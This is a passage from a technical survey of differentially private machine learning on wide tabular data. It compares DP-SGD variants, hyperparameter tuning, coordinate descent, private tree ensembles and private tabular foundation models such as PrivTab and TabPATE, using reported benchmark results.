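The CIFAR-10 sweep in *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference* covers large enough budgets to show this flat stretch. Accuracy was 57% at ε = 8, 62% at ε = 16 and 68% at ε = 64, compared with 90% for the undefended model. Increasing the budget eightfold, from ε = 8 to ε = 64, recovered only a third of the accuracy lost at ε = 8. De and colleagues' curve was still rising at ε = 8, by about as much per doubling as at ε = 2, so a well-tuned model may reach the flat stretch at a larger budget.

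Noise can still affect training when the privacy budget is too large for the formal guarantee to mean much. In *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*, McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained models with 4.5 million to 778 million parameters at 18 noise levels to estimate how best to divide a fixed amount of computation between model size and training. Without privacy, the usual recommendation is 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) of training text per parameter. With ε between 1 and 10, the best ratio was typically between 1,000 and 100,000 tokens per parameter. Even at ε = 1,000, the best ratio was more like the one at ε = 1 than the non-private one.

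### More records act like a larger budget

The small-budget rule also shows what happens when the dataset grows. Since q = B/n, the noise on the average gradient is

s = σC/B = C · √(T · ln(1/δ)) / (nε).

The batch size cancels, and the number of records and the budget appear only as the product nε. Doubling the number of records therefore reduces the noise as much as doubling the budget, but without weakening anyone's privacy guarantee. In a larger dataset, each record makes up a smaller share of the average, so less noise is enough to hide it. Rare features benefit in the same way, because a dataset twice as large has about twice as many records that affect each weight.

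More records also improve ordinary training. This may be why Li and colleagues' Purchase-100 baseline, which was trained on twice as many records as Chen and Pattabiraman's, was more accurate.

Records and budget no longer substitute for each other once σ is small. McKenna and colleagues calculated the noise on the average gradient, σC/B, for 16,000 training steps. At a fixed batch size, adding records or budget eventually had almost no effect on the noise, but increasing the batch size along with either one kept reducing it. For a table with 20,000 records, a larger budget may therefore reduce the noise very little unless the batch size also grows.

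### When longer training helps or hurts

More steps bring the model closer to the minimum, but at a fixed budget they also require more noise per step. On the quadratic loss, the excess after T steps is approximately

starting excess · e^(−2ηhT) + ηs²/4.

The first term comes from unfinished training and shrinks as T grows. The second comes from noise and grows in proportion to ηT/(nε)², because s² is proportional to T. Longer training therefore helps while the first term dominates and hurts afterwards.

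Both terms depend on the learning rate η and the number of steps T only through their product, so doubling T while halving η changes almost nothing in this model. The harm comes from moving too far in total. The best value of ηT rises by about 0.7/h each time nε doubles, because more training is worthwhile when there is less noise. Even with the best ηT, the excess loss on this quadratic falls almost as fast as 1/ε². The milder 1/ε result after retuning concerns the gradient length and also covers losses with weaker curvature.

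*Statistical Inference for Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2025) gives conditions under which extra steps add almost no error from privacy noise. For private gradient descent on the full dataset, this error is of order √T/(nμ), so it grows with the number of steps T. For the version of DP-SGD studied there, it is of order 1/(nμ) for any T, because averaging over the steps cancels the extra noise. In a linear regression with 1,000 records and three features, DP-SGD needed about 8,000 steps to come close to the exact solution, and a network with a million parameters is a much harder case.

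Experiments with larger models confirm that the best training length rises with the budget. *Differentially Private Natural Gradient Descent* (2026) reports a grid search for a private method that adjusts its steps to the curvature of the loss. On CIFAR-10, the best number of steps was 840 at ε = 1, 1,920 at ε = 4 and 2,640 at ε = 8, and the best learning rate also doubled. The number of steps rose faster than the quadratic predicts, perhaps because a network always has flatter directions left to learn. McKenna and colleagues also found that more steps work better at larger budgets, and that using one configuration for every budget lowers accuracy.

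Unfinished training may also explain part of the jump in accuracy on the 10-class purchase data. Nasr and colleagues used noise multipliers that differed by at most a factor of two, so the run at ε = 1 probably had far fewer steps than the run at ε = 10. A longer run at ε = 1, with more noise per step, might have exceeded 37% accuracy.

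## Changes to DP-SGD that recover accuracy

Many proposed improvements keep DP-SGD's noisy gradient steps and change something around them: the features, the clipping rule, the training settings or the set of weights that training updates. Most of the evidence for them comes from images and text. The widest table in the experiments below has 87 columns, compared with about 6,170 in Texas-100. The only one of these changes with a result on Texas-100 is ordinary tuning, in Kuehne-Schlinkert's small search over learning rates and training lengths. (The Stack Overflow test of sign-based updates used wider data, but without properly calculated budgets.)

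### Centring the features privately

A feature that has nearly the same value in every record lengthens every gradient without helping the model tell records apart. *The Importance of Feature Preprocessing for Differentially Private Linear Optimization* (Sun, Suresh and Menon, 2023) proves that such features alone can make DP-SGD fail.

In the paper's example, each record has two features. The first equals a large number μ for everyone. The second is either 1 or −1 and always matches the label, so a linear classifier only needs a positive weight on the second feature and none on the first.

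At the start, each record's gradient has a component of size μ on the first weight and 1 on the second, so its length is √(μ² + 1). On the first weight, the gradients from the two classes point in opposite directions and cancel. On the second weight, all the gradients point the same way, but clipping to length C shrinks each component from 1 to about C/μ. The noise on that weight, averaged over the run, is of order C/(nε). Signal and noise are both proportional to C, so changing the clipping norm doesn't help. When n is below μ/ε, the noise exceeds the signal and the weight has a substantial chance of ending with the wrong sign. The proof covers any batch size, learning rate, number of steps and starting point.

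A better private method for averaging the gradients might not help either. The records differ by only 2, but their gradients differ by 2μ.

Subtracting the average record solves the problem, because it turns the first feature into zero. The algorithm that Sun and colleagues propose does this privately and gives each of its three private steps a third of the budget:

1. Estimate the average record with noise.
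2. Estimate a distance τ that nearly all records are within, measured from that average. The largest distance itself would need too much noise, since one record can change it completely.
3. Subtract the estimated average from every record, add a constant feature equal to τ, and shorten any record that is still longer than √2 · τ. Then run DP-SGD on the result.

Changing the constant term afterwards converts the model back to the original features. For plain DP-SGD, the bound on the excess loss is proportional to the length of the longest record. With centring, the main term of the bound is proportional to the diameter of the data, the largest distance between any two records. Sun and colleagues prove that no private algorithm can improve on that term in general, apart from logarithmic factors.

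They tested a slightly modified version on images, with linear classifiers.

| Data | DP-SGD, ε = 1 | With centring, ε = 1 | DP-SGD, ε = 2 | With centring, ε = 2 | Non-private |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 87.4% | 92.0% | 89.6% | 92.3% | 92.9% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 77.2% | 84.0% | 78.7% | 84.5% | 85.0% |
| CIFAR-100, pretrained features | 70.6% | 71.6% | 73.8% | 74.4% | 78.5% |

At ε = 1, centring recovered more than 80% of the lost accuracy on the first two datasets and about 13% on the third.

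Sparse tables probably gain much less from centring. Two customers who each bought 25 products, with none in common, have records of length 5 that are 7.1 apart. The diameter is then larger than the length of the longest record, so the theorem guarantees no improvement. On average, centring lowers the squared length of a binary record by the sum of the squared column frequencies. If each of 600 columns is active in 4% of records, the average squared length falls only from 24 to 23. With 20 more columns that are active in 90% of records, it would fall from 42 to about 25. Centring could therefore help on a hospital table where several codes appear in nearly every record, but hardly at all on a table of rare purchases.

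The total failure in the example can't explain the losses on the benchmark tables either. It happens only when records are longer than nε, but a Texas-100 record with 100 active features has length 10, and the training set has thousands of records.

### Scaling each record to unit length

Dividing each record by its own length is simpler and uses no privacy budget, because each record's scaling depends only on that record. In a softmax layer without a constant term, the gradient's length is the length of the prediction error times the record's length, so after scaling it can't exceed √2. With C = √2, clipping never changes a gradient, so there is no clipping bias. In the earlier example of 90 customers in class A and 10 in class B with identical purchases, the model would settle at the correct 10% probability for class B instead of 0.8%.

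If all records have the same length, though, scaling has the same effect as using a larger C and a smaller learning rate. With 100 active features in every record, it is equivalent to setting C to 14.1 on the original data. Scaling has an added benefit when lengths vary, because noise sized for a record with 400 active features no longer obscures the contribution of a record with 4.

Scaling also changes what the model learns, because each purchase counts for less in a long record than in a short one. Clipping has a similar effect early in training, but training on scaled records at least moves the model towards the true optimum for those records. None of the experiments discussed here isolates the effect of scaling on Purchase-100 or Texas-100, though testing it would take little compute.

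### Limiting the weights instead of the gradients

In *DP-SGD with weight clipping*, Barczewski and Ramon (2023) remove gradient clipping. Instead, they limit the size of the network's weights and use the weights to calculate the maximum possible length of a gradient.

For the weights of one layer, the gradient's length is at most

τ · (product of the norms of all later layers) · X.

Here τ is the steepest slope of the loss with respect to the network's output, a layer's norm is the largest factor by which it can stretch its input, and X is the length of the longest input to the layer being updated. The activation functions must not stretch their inputs. After each step, the algorithm shrinks any layer whose norm exceeds a preset limit. It recalculates the bound at every step, so a network with small weights gets less noise. This calculation uses no extra privacy budget because the current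 weights are already the output of a private step.

If the method is run without noise and converges, it reaches a local optimum among networks within the weight limit. That limit may exclude the best network, but this is easier to detect than clipping bias because researchers can check whether the final weights lie at the limit.

Barczewski and Ramon compared the two methods on seven tables with fully connected networks, tuning both by Bayesian optimization.

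| Table | Records | Features | ε | DP-SGD | Weight clipping | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 48,842 | 14 | 0.41 | 82.4% | 83.1% | 0.7 |
| Android permissions | 29,333 | 87 | 1.27 | 95.1% | 95.9% | 0.8 |
| Breast Cancer | 569 | 32 | 1.67 | 77.3% | 79.8% | 2.5 |
| Default Credit | 30,000 | 24 | 1.44 | 80.9% | 81.6% | 0.7 |
| Dropout (students) | 4,424 | 36 | 1.33 | 76.3% | 81.9% | 5.6 |
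| German Credit | 1,000 | 20 | 3.85 | 73.5% | 74.6% | 1.1 |
| Nursery | 12,960 | 8 | 1.43 | 91.9% | 93.1% | 1.2 |

Weight clipping did better than DP-SGD on all seven tables, but the gain was below 1 point on the three largest, including Android, the widest. A variant that forces every layer's weight norm to equal the limit did worse than DP-SGD, so letting the weights stay small matters. The experiments used δ = 1/n, which is looser than usually recommended.

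These results are encouraging, but the tables differ greatly from Texas-100 in width and number of classes, and all the budgets are below 4. X is also a problem for sparse tables. In the first layer, X is the length of the longest record, so one patient with 400 active codes determines how much noise is added for patients with 25, whose gradients can be at most a quarter as long. If X comes from the records in the batch, as in the paper's formula, one long record also changes the scaling of the other records' gradients. A fixed limit on record length, or scaling records to unit length, would avoid both problems.

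### Correcting or reshaping the clipping

Error feedback keeps gradient clipping but remembers what it removed. Zhang, Bu and colleagues (2023), in *Differentially Private SGD Without Clipping Bias*, store the accumulated difference between the true and the clipped updates in a vector e. At each step they

- average the clipped gradients as usual and add e, itself clipped to a second norm C₂, to get an update v;
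- move the parameters by v plus noise;
- add the true average gradient minus v to e.

When training settles, v must average zero, or the parameters would keep moving. The true average gradient must equal v, or e would keep changing. The true average gradient is therefore zero, which plain DP-SGD can't guarantee. In the earlier clipping example with the numbers −3, −3 and 9, the clipped gradients average 1/3 at the mean and push the model away from it. With error feedback, e settles at −1/3 and cancels the push, provided C₂ is at least 1/3.

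The stored error contains unclipped private gradients, so it must stay secret, and the usual privacy analysis doesn't apply. The paper's analysis requires somewhat more noise than DP-SGD, and how much more depends on C₂. The method was more accurate than DP-SGD in the paper's experiments, which used images and text. On a sparse table, the extra noise could outweigh the benefit at small privacy budgets, where clipping causes less of the accuracy loss.

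*Curvature-Aware Clipping*, from October 2026, changes how the algorithm measures a gradient's length. It gives less weight to directions in which gradients are usually large, so clipping distorts those directions less. They also receive more of the noise, but the total noise variance stays the same. The method estimates the typical gradient size for each parameter from earlier noisy gradients, after correcting for the known amount of noise in them, so it uses no additional privacy budget.

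The gains over DP-SGD on nine image and text datasets, at privacy budgets of 2 to 8, ranged from 0.06 to 1.3 points. Five of these gains were 0.2 points or less.

On sparse tables, this geometry would add less noise to the weights of rare features than to those of common features, because their gradients are typically small. But those gradients are also the hardest to detect in the noisy updates. Gradients from records with rare features would also have larger norms under this geometry, so clipping would shrink them more. It isn't obvious whether the reduced noise would outweigh these drawbacks.

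### Learning rate, clipping norm and batch size

Tuning hyperparameters needs no new algorithm, and it can affect accuracy more than any of these changes to clipping. In *R+R*, Morsbach, Reubold and Strufe trained image and text models with 3,822 random combinations of hyperparameters, at privacy budgets of 3 to 7.5. The learning rate and clipping norm together explained about 60% of the variation in accuracy, while batch size and the number of epochs each explained less than 3% on its own.

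The clipping norm C and the learning rate have to be chosen together, because once clipping shortens every gradient, lowering C acts like lowering the learning rate. Ponomareva and colleagues trained an image classifier with noise and found that accuracy stayed at 11% to 12% as C varied from 0.001 to 1, as long as the product of C and the learning rate stayed at 8. At C = 100, accuracy was below 1% at every learning rate they tested.

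They recommend first training without noise at several values of C and choosing the smallest one that hurts accuracy only slightly, then adding noise and searching for the learning rate again. The second search recovers much of the accuracy lost to a small C. Without noise, the same image classifier reached 50% at C = 0.1 and 59% at C = 100, a modest difference for a thousandfold change in C. This is another reason to suspect that part of the 8.2 points lost to clipping on Purchase-100 came from a learning rate that was too low for C = 1.

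The evidence on batch size looks contradictory. Bao and Bindschaedler (2025), in *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning (Extended Version)*, repeated experiments from 11 papers and found that large batches with a high noise multiplier consistently worked well, but Morsbach and colleagues couldn't confirm that larger batches help in general.

One possible explanation is that increasing the batch size reduces noise less once the batch is already large. With n = 20,000 records, T = 1,000 steps and ε = 8, the bell-curve approximation shows that increasing the batch from 500 to 2,000 lowers the noise on the average gradient by about a third, while increasing it from 2,000 to the full 20,000 lowers it by only another 5%. Ponomareva and colleagues give a rule of thumb for the batch size at which the benefit fades, n · √(ε/T), which is about 1,800 here. Morsbach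 and colleagues drew batch sizes uniformly up to the whole dataset, so about 90% of their batches contained more than a tenth of the records, where there was probably little left to gain. They also compared batch sizes at a given number of epochs, so larger batches meant fewer steps.

For a table the size of Purchase-100, batches of 1,000 or 2,000 examples seem a sensible starting point. Increasing the batch size from 500 to 2,000 for the same number of steps quadruples the computation, which is manageable for a small network.

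### The privacy cost of tuning

Each tuning run on private data can reveal something about the records, even if the researcher publishes only the best model. Many papers leave this privacy loss out of the reported budget. Sun and colleagues, for instance, searched over batch size, step size, training length and how to divide the budget, and state that their accuracies don't account for the privacy loss from that search.

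Repeated runs can add a lot to the total ε. In the bell-curve description, six runs with the same μ have a combined μ √6 times as large. Six runs at ε = 8 would then total about ε = 23. To keep the total at 8, each run could use only about ε = 2.6. Santana de Oliveira and colleagues found the same effect in practice when they estimated ε = 27 for a search that ended with a run at ε = 5.

This sum assumes that an attacker sees all six models. Bao and Bindschaedler point to newer methods that choose the settings privately and account for the search, but they expect accuracy to fall once the search counts toward the privacy budget. Tuning on a similar public table, if there is one, uses none of that budget. If researchers tune on the private data without counting the search, part of the accuracy they recover at a stated ε comes from an unreported increase in the budget.

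### Training fewer weights of a pretrained model

A pretrained network already contains useful features, so private training may only need to adjust a small part of it. Wang and Chen (2025), in *Exploring the benefits of differentially private pre-training and fine-tuning for table transformers*, tested this on census tables. They used TabTransformer, a network that represents each categorical column by a vector and lets the columns' vectors influence one another. They pretrained it on records from California and fine-tuned it on records from Indiana, both with DP-SGD. Each state's records appear in only one stage, so the people in each state have their own privacy budget.

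One fine-tuning method trained an adapter, a small module placed between frozen layers. The adapter has 1,424 trainable weights, compared with 206,193 for the whole network. The table gives accuracy on predicting whether someone earns more than $50,000, with the same privacy budget for both stages.

| ε for each stage | All weights | Adapter only | Indiana only, no pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
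| 0.5 | 43.5% | 69.9% | 63.3% |
| 1 | 68.1% | 71.4% | 68.9% |
| 8 | 72.5% | 73.5% | 70.1% |
| 32 | 75.4% | 74.8% | 71.0% |

The adapter was 26 points ahead at ε = 0.5, 1 point ahead at ε = 8, and slightly behind at ε = 32. An accuracy of 43.5% on a two-class task is worse than guessing, so the first row partly reflects a failed training run. Wang and Chen used batches of 64 throughout, which is very small for private training and probably hurt full fine-tuning most. At large budgets, training fewer weights made little difference, but pretraining still added 3 to 4 points. Some of that gain comes from extra data, because the California dataset had more than five times as many records as the Indiana dataset.

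The tables tested have at most 19 features and two classes. In a TabTransformer, every column interacts with every other, so there are at most 361 pairs on these tables but 38 million on Texas-100. Pretraining also needs another table with the same columns, such as hospital records from another state that uses the same codes.

Image results suggest that the number of classes affects whether it is better to train all of a pretrained network's weights or only its last layer. Bao and Bindschaedler fine-tuned a pretrained image network for five epochs with DP-SGD. On Caltech-256, which has 256 classes of object, training all the weights gave 30.6% accuracy and training only the last layer gave 80.7%. On SUN397, which has 397 classes of scene, the accuracies were 43.5% and 67.9%. On two datasets with ten or fewer classes, satellite photographs and skin lesions, training all the weights was better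 by 2 to 5 points. Five epochs is short, and a longer run might have narrowed the gap on the first two datasets. Still, a frozen network with a small trainable last layer looks like the safer choice for 100 classes, if a suitable pretrained network exists.

### Better features or much more data

Tramèr and Boneh argued in 2021 that private learning needs better features or much more data. As an alternative to pretraining, they computed image features with fixed, hand-designed filters, which use no privacy budget, and trained only the rest of the model privately. In Bao and Bindschaedler's replication on CIFAR-10, this method reached 60.9% accuracy at ε = 1 and 72.4% at ε = 8. De and colleagues' method, which learns its features privately, reached 56.8% and 78.7%. Fixed features help when noise would ruin learned ones, but they limit accuracy once the budget is large enough to learn better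 features.

Purchase and hospital tables have no standard filters of this kind, but public classifications could serve a similar purpose. For example, a hospital could group rare diagnosis codes into the broader categories of the official coding system. If ten related codes each occur in 10 records, the group occurs in up to 100. In the earlier calculation at σ = 1.7, grouping raises the highest possible signal-to-noise ratio from 0.9 to 9.3. A model trained only on the groups can't distinguish the codes within them, so at large budgets it may help to keep the original columns too.

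They also argue for using more training data, which is easiest on Purchase-100 because typical experiments train on at most about a tenth of its records.

### Which published gains hold up

Bao and Bindschaedler reproduced the reported results of all 11 methods, but only seven kept their full gains on new datasets, networks or privacy budgets. The study covered only images and didn't include private centring, weight clipping, error feedback or curvature-aware clipping.

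Two of the four methods that fell short were clipping techniques. Automatic clipping, which rescales every gradient to nearly the same length, scored 98.14% on MNIST, against 98.15% for ordinary clipping. The other, designed mainly to save memory and time, made no significant difference on one pretrained network and lowered accuracy by 2.3 points on another. Combining methods often did not improve accuracy either.

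Random variation between runs makes small accuracy gains hard to judge. When Bao and Bindschaedler trained the same private CIFAR-10 network 500 times at ε = 8, changing only the random seed, accuracy ranged from 64.1% to 68.6%. They also simulated a researcher who compares the best three of ten runs with three ordinary runs of the same method. At ε = 8, checking that the error bars don't overlap, a common rule of thumb, led to a false finding of improvement in 36% of cases, compared with 15% for a paired statistical test. Picking a favourable seed also breaks the privacy guarantee, which depends on the noise being truly random.

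Most of the replicated gains are also hard to transfer to tables. The largest came from averaging each photograph's gradient over several altered copies, which raised CIFAR-10 accuracy from 71.7% to 77.8% at ε = 8. Others depend on the order of layers in an image network or on pretraining with synthetic images. Using large batches with correspondingly more noise is the only replicated improvement that a researcher could apply to Texas-100 without changing anything else.

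## Private methods that replace DP-SGD on tables

DP-SGD releases a noisy value for every weight at every step. Other private learners release much less, such as the position of a single weight or one noisy summary of the whole table. If one of them came close to the baseline on Purchase-100 or Texas-100 at a privacy budget of 4 or 8, most of the accuracy loss would come from DP-SGD rather than the privacy guarantee. The experiments in this section don't use those two tables, so we have to rely on results from other tables and on how each method's noise grows with the number of columns.

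### Changing one weight at a time

A linear model for a wide table may need only a few of its columns. Private Frank-Wolfe, which Talwar and colleagues introduced in 2015, relies on this. It requires the absolute values of the weights to sum to at most r. With two classes and d columns, the allowed region has 2d corners, each with one weight at r or −r and all the others at zero. *SoK* (Khanna, Raff and Inkawhich, 2024), a review of private linear models, describes the method.

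1. Compute the average gradient over all records.
2. Score every corner by how much the loss should change in its direction. Apart from a constant, the score is r times one entry of the gradient, with a plus or minus sign.
3. Add random noise to every score and pick the corner with the lowest result.
4. Move the weights part of the way towards that corner.

*High-Dimensional Private Empirical Risk Minimization by Greedy Coordinate Descent* (Mangold, Bellet and colleagues, 2022) presents a private version of greedy coordinate descent, a method that sets no limit on the weights. Each step adds noise to every gradient entry, rescales the entries by the curvature of the loss, and picks the largest in absolute value. It then measures that entry again with fresh noise and updates only the corresponding weight.

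Both methods keep the noisy scores secret and reveal only which score is largest. A single record can change many scores at once, but the privacy loss from this release depends only on the largest change in any one score. More columns still reduce accuracy somewhat, because each adds another chance that noise will cause a useless weight to be selected. Both methods use Laplace noise, for which the largest of d noise values averages about (ln d + 0.58) times the noise scale. This is 7.0 times the scale for 600 columns and 9.3 times for 6,170. Ten times as many columns therefore raise the largest noise value by a third, while the length of DP-SGD's noise vector more than triples.

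The advantage depends on the solution. For convex losses, Mangold and colleagues prove that the excess training loss is of order log p/(nε)^(2/3) if the sum of absolute differences between the starting weights and the optimal weights is small. A solution with a few large weights and many tiny ones can meet this condition. If the solution spreads over all the weights, the bound can grow to (p/(nε))^(2/3), which is worse than DP-SGD's bound.

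A model with 100 classes needs many weights because it has to learn something about every class. Suppose it makes T = 100 updates, one per class. In Mangold and colleagues' theorem, the noise scale for a binary feature is 8√(T · ln(1/δ))/(nε), where n is the number of training records. At ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, that is the most that about 270 records could contribute together. A softmax layer for Purchase-100 has 60,000 weights, and the largest of 60,000 such noise values is about as large as the most that 3,100 records could contribute. An average class has only 200 training records, so even a product bought by everyone in the class and nobody else wouldn't stand out from the noise.

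The constant in that formula is loose. Tighter accounting would reduce the 3,100 to roughly 600 at ε = 1 and 100 at ε = 8. At ε = 8, the method could find products that most of a class bought and few others did, but it would still miss weaker signals.

### Greedy coordinate descent against DP-SGD

Mangold and colleagues compared their greedy coordinate descent method with DP-SGD on seven datasets at ε = 1. The widest was dorothea, a drug-discovery table with 800 records and 88,119 sparse binary columns. On dorothea, and on an artificial regression table where only ten of 1,000 columns mattered, greedy coordinate descent was the only method that reduced the training objective. On madelon, an artificial table with about 500 columns, DP-SGD also made little progress and the greedy method did better. The greedy method had no advantage on a housing table with eight columns or on a table with 202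 columns whose solution used many of them.

These results agree with the theory, but they measure the training objective, not accuracy on new records. With 800 records and 88,119 columns, a model can improve the training objective without predicting new records any better. The DP-SGD baseline was also weak. Mangold and colleagues tuned its step size, clipping and training length, but used batches of one record, so averaging did not reduce the noise in each step. Larger batches would probably have helped.

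Khanna and colleagues tested about 16 algorithms at privacy budgets from ε = 0.1 to ε = 5. The table gives test accuracy at ε = 5 on their three binary classification tasks. For greedy coordinate descent, it shows the best of three versions. The last column instead uses ε = 100 and δ = 0.999, which gives practically no privacy.

| Table | Records | Columns | Frank-Wolfe | Greedy coordinate descent | DP-SGD | DP-SGD, practically no privacy |
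|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart | 270 | 13 | 65.1% | 79.5% | 62.7% | 67.1% |
| DBworld (e-mails) | 64 | 229 | 47.7% | 71.5% | 41.5% | 51.5% |
| RCV1 (news articles) | 500 | 500 | 51.8% | 59.7% | 53.0% | 48.7% |

Greedy coordinate descent beat DP-SGD by 7 to 30 points, but this lead is much less impressive given that DP-SGD did little better than guessing on two of the tables even with practically no privacy (last column). Something other than privacy noise was therefore limiting its accuracy. On Heart, DP-SGD's accuracy was identical at every budget from 0.1 to 5.

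Frank-Wolfe was not the best method at any of these budgets. On RCV1 it had the highest accuracy, 64.4%, when there was practically no privacy, but it was close to chance at ε = 5. Khanna and colleagues think greedy coordinate descent did well because it adjusts its noise to the scale of each column. That would help less on a table of zeros and ones, where one record can change the gradient by the same amount in every column.

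To save computation, Khanna and colleagues kept 500 records from RCV1 and compressed its 47,236 sparse columns to 500 dense ones, so the test no longer involved sparse data. A single entry in their results still took 12 to 36 hours to compute.

Noise causes some of the slowness. Without privacy, software for sparse data can skip every zero, so a step takes time proportional to k rather than d. Adding noise to each entry fills in the zeros. Khanna and colleagues report that their private models came out completely dense, even with a penalty meant to keep most weights at zero. That can't be true of greedy coordinate descent on a wide table if it starts from zero, because 100 steps can change at most 100 weights. Khanna and colleagues cite one version of Frank-Wolfe for sparse data that runs up to 10,000 times faster.

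### Random trees on sparse columns

Decision trees are a common choice for tables when privacy isn't a concern. *Lumberjack* (Lebeda, Erb and colleagues, 2026) argues that trees may also suit private learning, because DP-SGD's noise grows with the size of the model. A tree uses the data to choose its splits and to decide what each leaf predicts. Choosing splits privately takes a lot of noise, so many private random forests choose them at random and use the whole privacy budget on the leaves.

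Random splits separate sparse records poorly. Suppose every column is active in 4% of records, which is roughly the rate when each customer has bought 25 of 600 products. After ten random splits, 66% of the records are inactive in every column tested and end up in the same leaf. If every column is active in only 0.1% of records, that share rises to 99%. The leaf then predicts its most common class, and Lebeda and colleagues say fully random trees often fail this way.

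Lumberjack grows much deeper random trees and then privately removes branches that hold too few records. It tests the nodes at a middle level first. If a node there holds enough records, so do all the nodes above it, and if it holds too few, so do all the nodes below it. Repeating this on the remaining parts of the tree involves each record in at most 1 + log₂ h tests, where h is the number of levels, while testing every node would involve it in h tests. The noise grows with the square root of the number of tests per record, so for a tree with 100 levels it is 2.6 times that of a single test instead of 10 times. After 100 splits on columns that are each active in 4% of records, only about 2% of records would still be in the leaf reached by answering "no" at every split, so deep trees might work on sparse data.

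In experiments, Lumberjack consistently did better than earlier private random forests, even though some of those forests had an unfair advantage from privacy errors, which Lebeda and colleagues found in more than ten earlier papers. But earlier private forests were weak, so beating them doesn't imply that Lumberjack would beat a well-tuned DP-SGD model.

### Explainable boosting machines

Boosting builds trees one after another, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. *Federated Boosted Decision Trees with Differential Privacy* (2022) notes that private boosting had received much less attention than private random forests. *Privacy-Preserving Gradient Boosting Decision Trees* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2019) presents one private boosting method, DPBoost, which tightens the limits on each record's influence and divides the privacy budget among the trees.

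*Accuracy, Interpretability, and Differential Privacy via Explainable Boosting* (Nori, Caruana and colleagues, 2021) compared DPBoost with a simpler model, the explainable boosting machine. This model learns a separate function for each column and adds the results, so it can't learn interactions between columns. Training visits the columns in a fixed order and fits a small tree with random splits to one column at a time, so only the errors in each leaf still need protection. The algorithm adds Gaussian noise to the sum of these errors and divides the result by a private count of the leaf's records.

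One study compared the private explainable boosting machine with DPBoost and private logistic regression on four two-class tables with 14 to 46 columns and 7,043 to 284,807 records. At ε = 4, the average AUC was 0.88 for the explainable boosting machine, 0.62 for DPBoost and 0.56 for logistic regression. Even at ε = 0.5, the explainable boosting machine's AUC was at most 0.05 lower than that of its non-private version.

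The comparison did not include a DP-SGD model. The logistic regression used a different private algorithm, and all methods ran with default settings. One of the tables was Adult. Santana de Oliveira and colleagues later found that tuned DP-SGD lost less than 0.04 in AUC on that table at ε = 5. A tuned DP-SGD model would therefore probably have come much closer to the winner than DPBoost or the logistic regression did.

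The privacy analysis also suggests that explainable boosting machines would do badly on wide tables. With E passes over d columns, the total privacy loss is

μ = √(E · d)/σ.

If a leaf has m records whose errors all have the same sign, their signal adds up to at most E · m over E passes and the noise to √E · σ, so the signal-to-noise ratio is at most m · μ/√d. At ε = 4, the signal can match the noise once the leaf has about 7 records on a table with 46 columns, 26 records with 600 columns, or 85 records with 6,170 columns. For DP-SGD with a linear model, the equivalent limit is about 11 records if each record has 100 active features, regardless of the number of columns.

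The boosting machine needs more records because every record falls into a leaf of every tree, even on columns where the record is zero. The machine uses privacy budget on all d columns, whereas under DP-SGD with a linear model, a record affects only the weights of its k active features.

*Improved Differentially Private Regression via Gradient Boosting* (2023) directly compared private boosting with noisy gradient descent on 33 regression tables, boosting private linear models instead of trees. Its method did better than both gradient descent with clipped per-sample gradients and private explainable boosting machines. The result is another reason to doubt that private boosting works because of trees, although predicting a number is a different task from choosing among 100 classes.

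### PrivTab

A tabular foundation model is a network that has learned from millions of simulated tables how to classify new ones. The user gives it labelled records, called the context, and it predicts labels for other records without further training. This does not keep the context private. Alrawajfeh, Diaconu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Provably Private Classification with a Tabular Foundation Model*, attacked two such models, TabPFN and TabICL, and could tell almost perfectly whether the most exposed record was in the context.

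Their own model, PrivTab, builds the privacy mechanism into the network.

1. It turns each labelled record into a list of 256 numbers, without looking at the other records.
2. It starts from 128 summary vectors that it learned on simulated data. Each record adds to each summary vector a vector of length at most 1.
3. It adds Gaussian noise to the sums. The summary vectors then exchange information among themselves, and the network reads the records again in the same way, three times in total.
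4. It predicts labels from the noisy summary alone, so the user can ask for any number of predictions at no further privacy cost.

Replacing one record moves each summary vector by at most 2, and all 128 vectors together by at most 2√128. Over three readings, a given μ requires noise with a standard deviation of 2√(128 · 3)/μ on each number. This noise level doesn't depend on the number of records, the number of columns or the network's 9.3 million parameters. At μ = 1.6 it is 24.5, so about 25 records that push a summary vector in the same direction match the noise in that direction.

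Alrawajfeh and colleagues tested PrivTab on 33 classification tables at six privacy levels, from μ = 0.05 to 1.6. The baselines were logistic regression and a network with one hidden layer, both trained with the private version of Adam. The baselines had to use part of their privacy budget to choose a learning rate, while PrivTab needs no tuning. PrivTab was more accurate at strong and moderate privacy levels, but the network caught up when privacy was weak (μ above 0.6). PrivTab's lead over the network was largest on small tables. PrivTab took about 10 milliseconds to process a table, compared with minutes for the baselines.

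The weakest privacy level tested, μ = 1.6, corresponds to an ε of about 7.6 at δ = 10⁻⁵ when privacy is defined by replacing one record with another. Papers usually state DP-SGD budgets for adding or removing a record, and under that definition the same noise gives PrivTab an ε of about 3.4. The experiments therefore stop below the large budgets at which DP-SGD still loses accuracy on Purchase-100 and Texas-100, and the neural network had already caught up by μ = 1.6.

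In its present form, PrivTab also can't process those tables. Its simulated training tables and its test tables had at most 120 columns and ten classes. The noise wouldn't increase with more columns, but the network would have to compress thousands of sparse columns into 256 numbers before it had any information about which ones mattered for the task. It's unknown whether it could learn to do this from simulated data.

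Preparing the data can make the noise needed for privacy depend on the number of columns again. In the main test, every method received columns standardized with their exact means and variances, which were not counted against the privacy budget. In a smaller test on five tables, Alrawajfeh and colleagues estimated the means and variances privately, with noise that grows with the square root of the number of columns. Binary columns could skip this step, since their range is already known.

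### TabPATE

*TabPATE* (Wahdany, Jagielski and colleagues, 2026) leaves the foundation model unchanged and protects the records that go into it. It divides the private records into separate groups and gives each group to its own copy of the model, called a teacher. It then generates unlabelled artificial records, and the teachers vote on a label for each one. If enough teachers agree, the algorithm adds noise to the votes and releases the winning label. The labelled artificial records become the context for a final model that anyone can use.

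Each private record belongs to one teacher, so it can change only one vote per question. A privacy accountant adds up the privacy loss from the votes and stops the process when the budget runs out. The released records satisfy (ε, δ)-differential privacy regardless of what the model later predicts from them.

The main test used five binary classification tables, each with at most 20 columns and between 748 and 5,404 records. At ε = 10, TabPATE averaged 71.2% balanced accuracy, compared with 76.7% for the non-private model and 52.3% for DP-SGD. At ε = 1, TabPATE averaged 55.6% and DP-SGD 51.9%.

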